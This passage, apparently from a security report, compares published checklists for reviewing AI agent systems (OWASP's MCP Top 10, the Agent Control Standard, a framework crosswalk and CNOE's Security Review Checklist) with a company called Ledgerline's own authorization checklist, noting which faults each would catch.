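OWASP's MCP Top 10, still in beta in November 2026, covers exposed tokens, permissions that expand over time, weak authentication and authorization, missing audit records, and context shared too widely between users or tasks. It also includes "shadow" MCP servers, which staff set up without approval. A reviewer using Ledgerline's checklist would find a shadow server only if the inventory in Tenant 1 were complete, so the reviewer should search the network for such servers as well as ask the engineers. The MCP list has no separate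 entry for human approval, and its entries are labeled 2025, so a reviewer also needs the July 2026 specification.

Two more OWASP resources may help. The Agent Control Standard, which OWASP received as a donation and announced in September, is about enforcing controls while an agent is running. The *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* matches 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks. It adds no tests, but it saves work when a customer asks how Ledgerline's findings relate to an ISO or NIST standard.

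The closest published match to an authorization review is the *Security Review Checklist* (2026) from CNOE, an open-source community for people who build internal software platforms. It has 72 questions about access control in CAIPE, CNOE's system of AI agents, and in the Slack bot that connects to it. Several are more precise than Ledgerline's. One is about what happens if an administrator disables an account after the user has linked it to Slack but before the bot exchanges a token. Another is about how long existing tokens keep working when the login service is down. CNOE also aims to apply 99% of permission changes within 15 minutes, and its reviewers must check that the specification explains how to test this.

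However, CNOE's reviewers use the list before anyone writes the code, to check whether the requirements are clear and complete, not whether the finished system meets them. Its questions about carrying the user's identity through every step might have exposed the problem with Ledgerline's nightly job, if the specification had included it. The reviewers would probably have missed the cache and refund faults, because no question covers stored answers, the recipients of an output or an approval tied to an exact amount.

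Ledgerline can use questions like CNOE's when designing a feature and its own checklist before releasing it. AISVS is the better source for matters outside an authorization review, such as tampering with the model or its training data.
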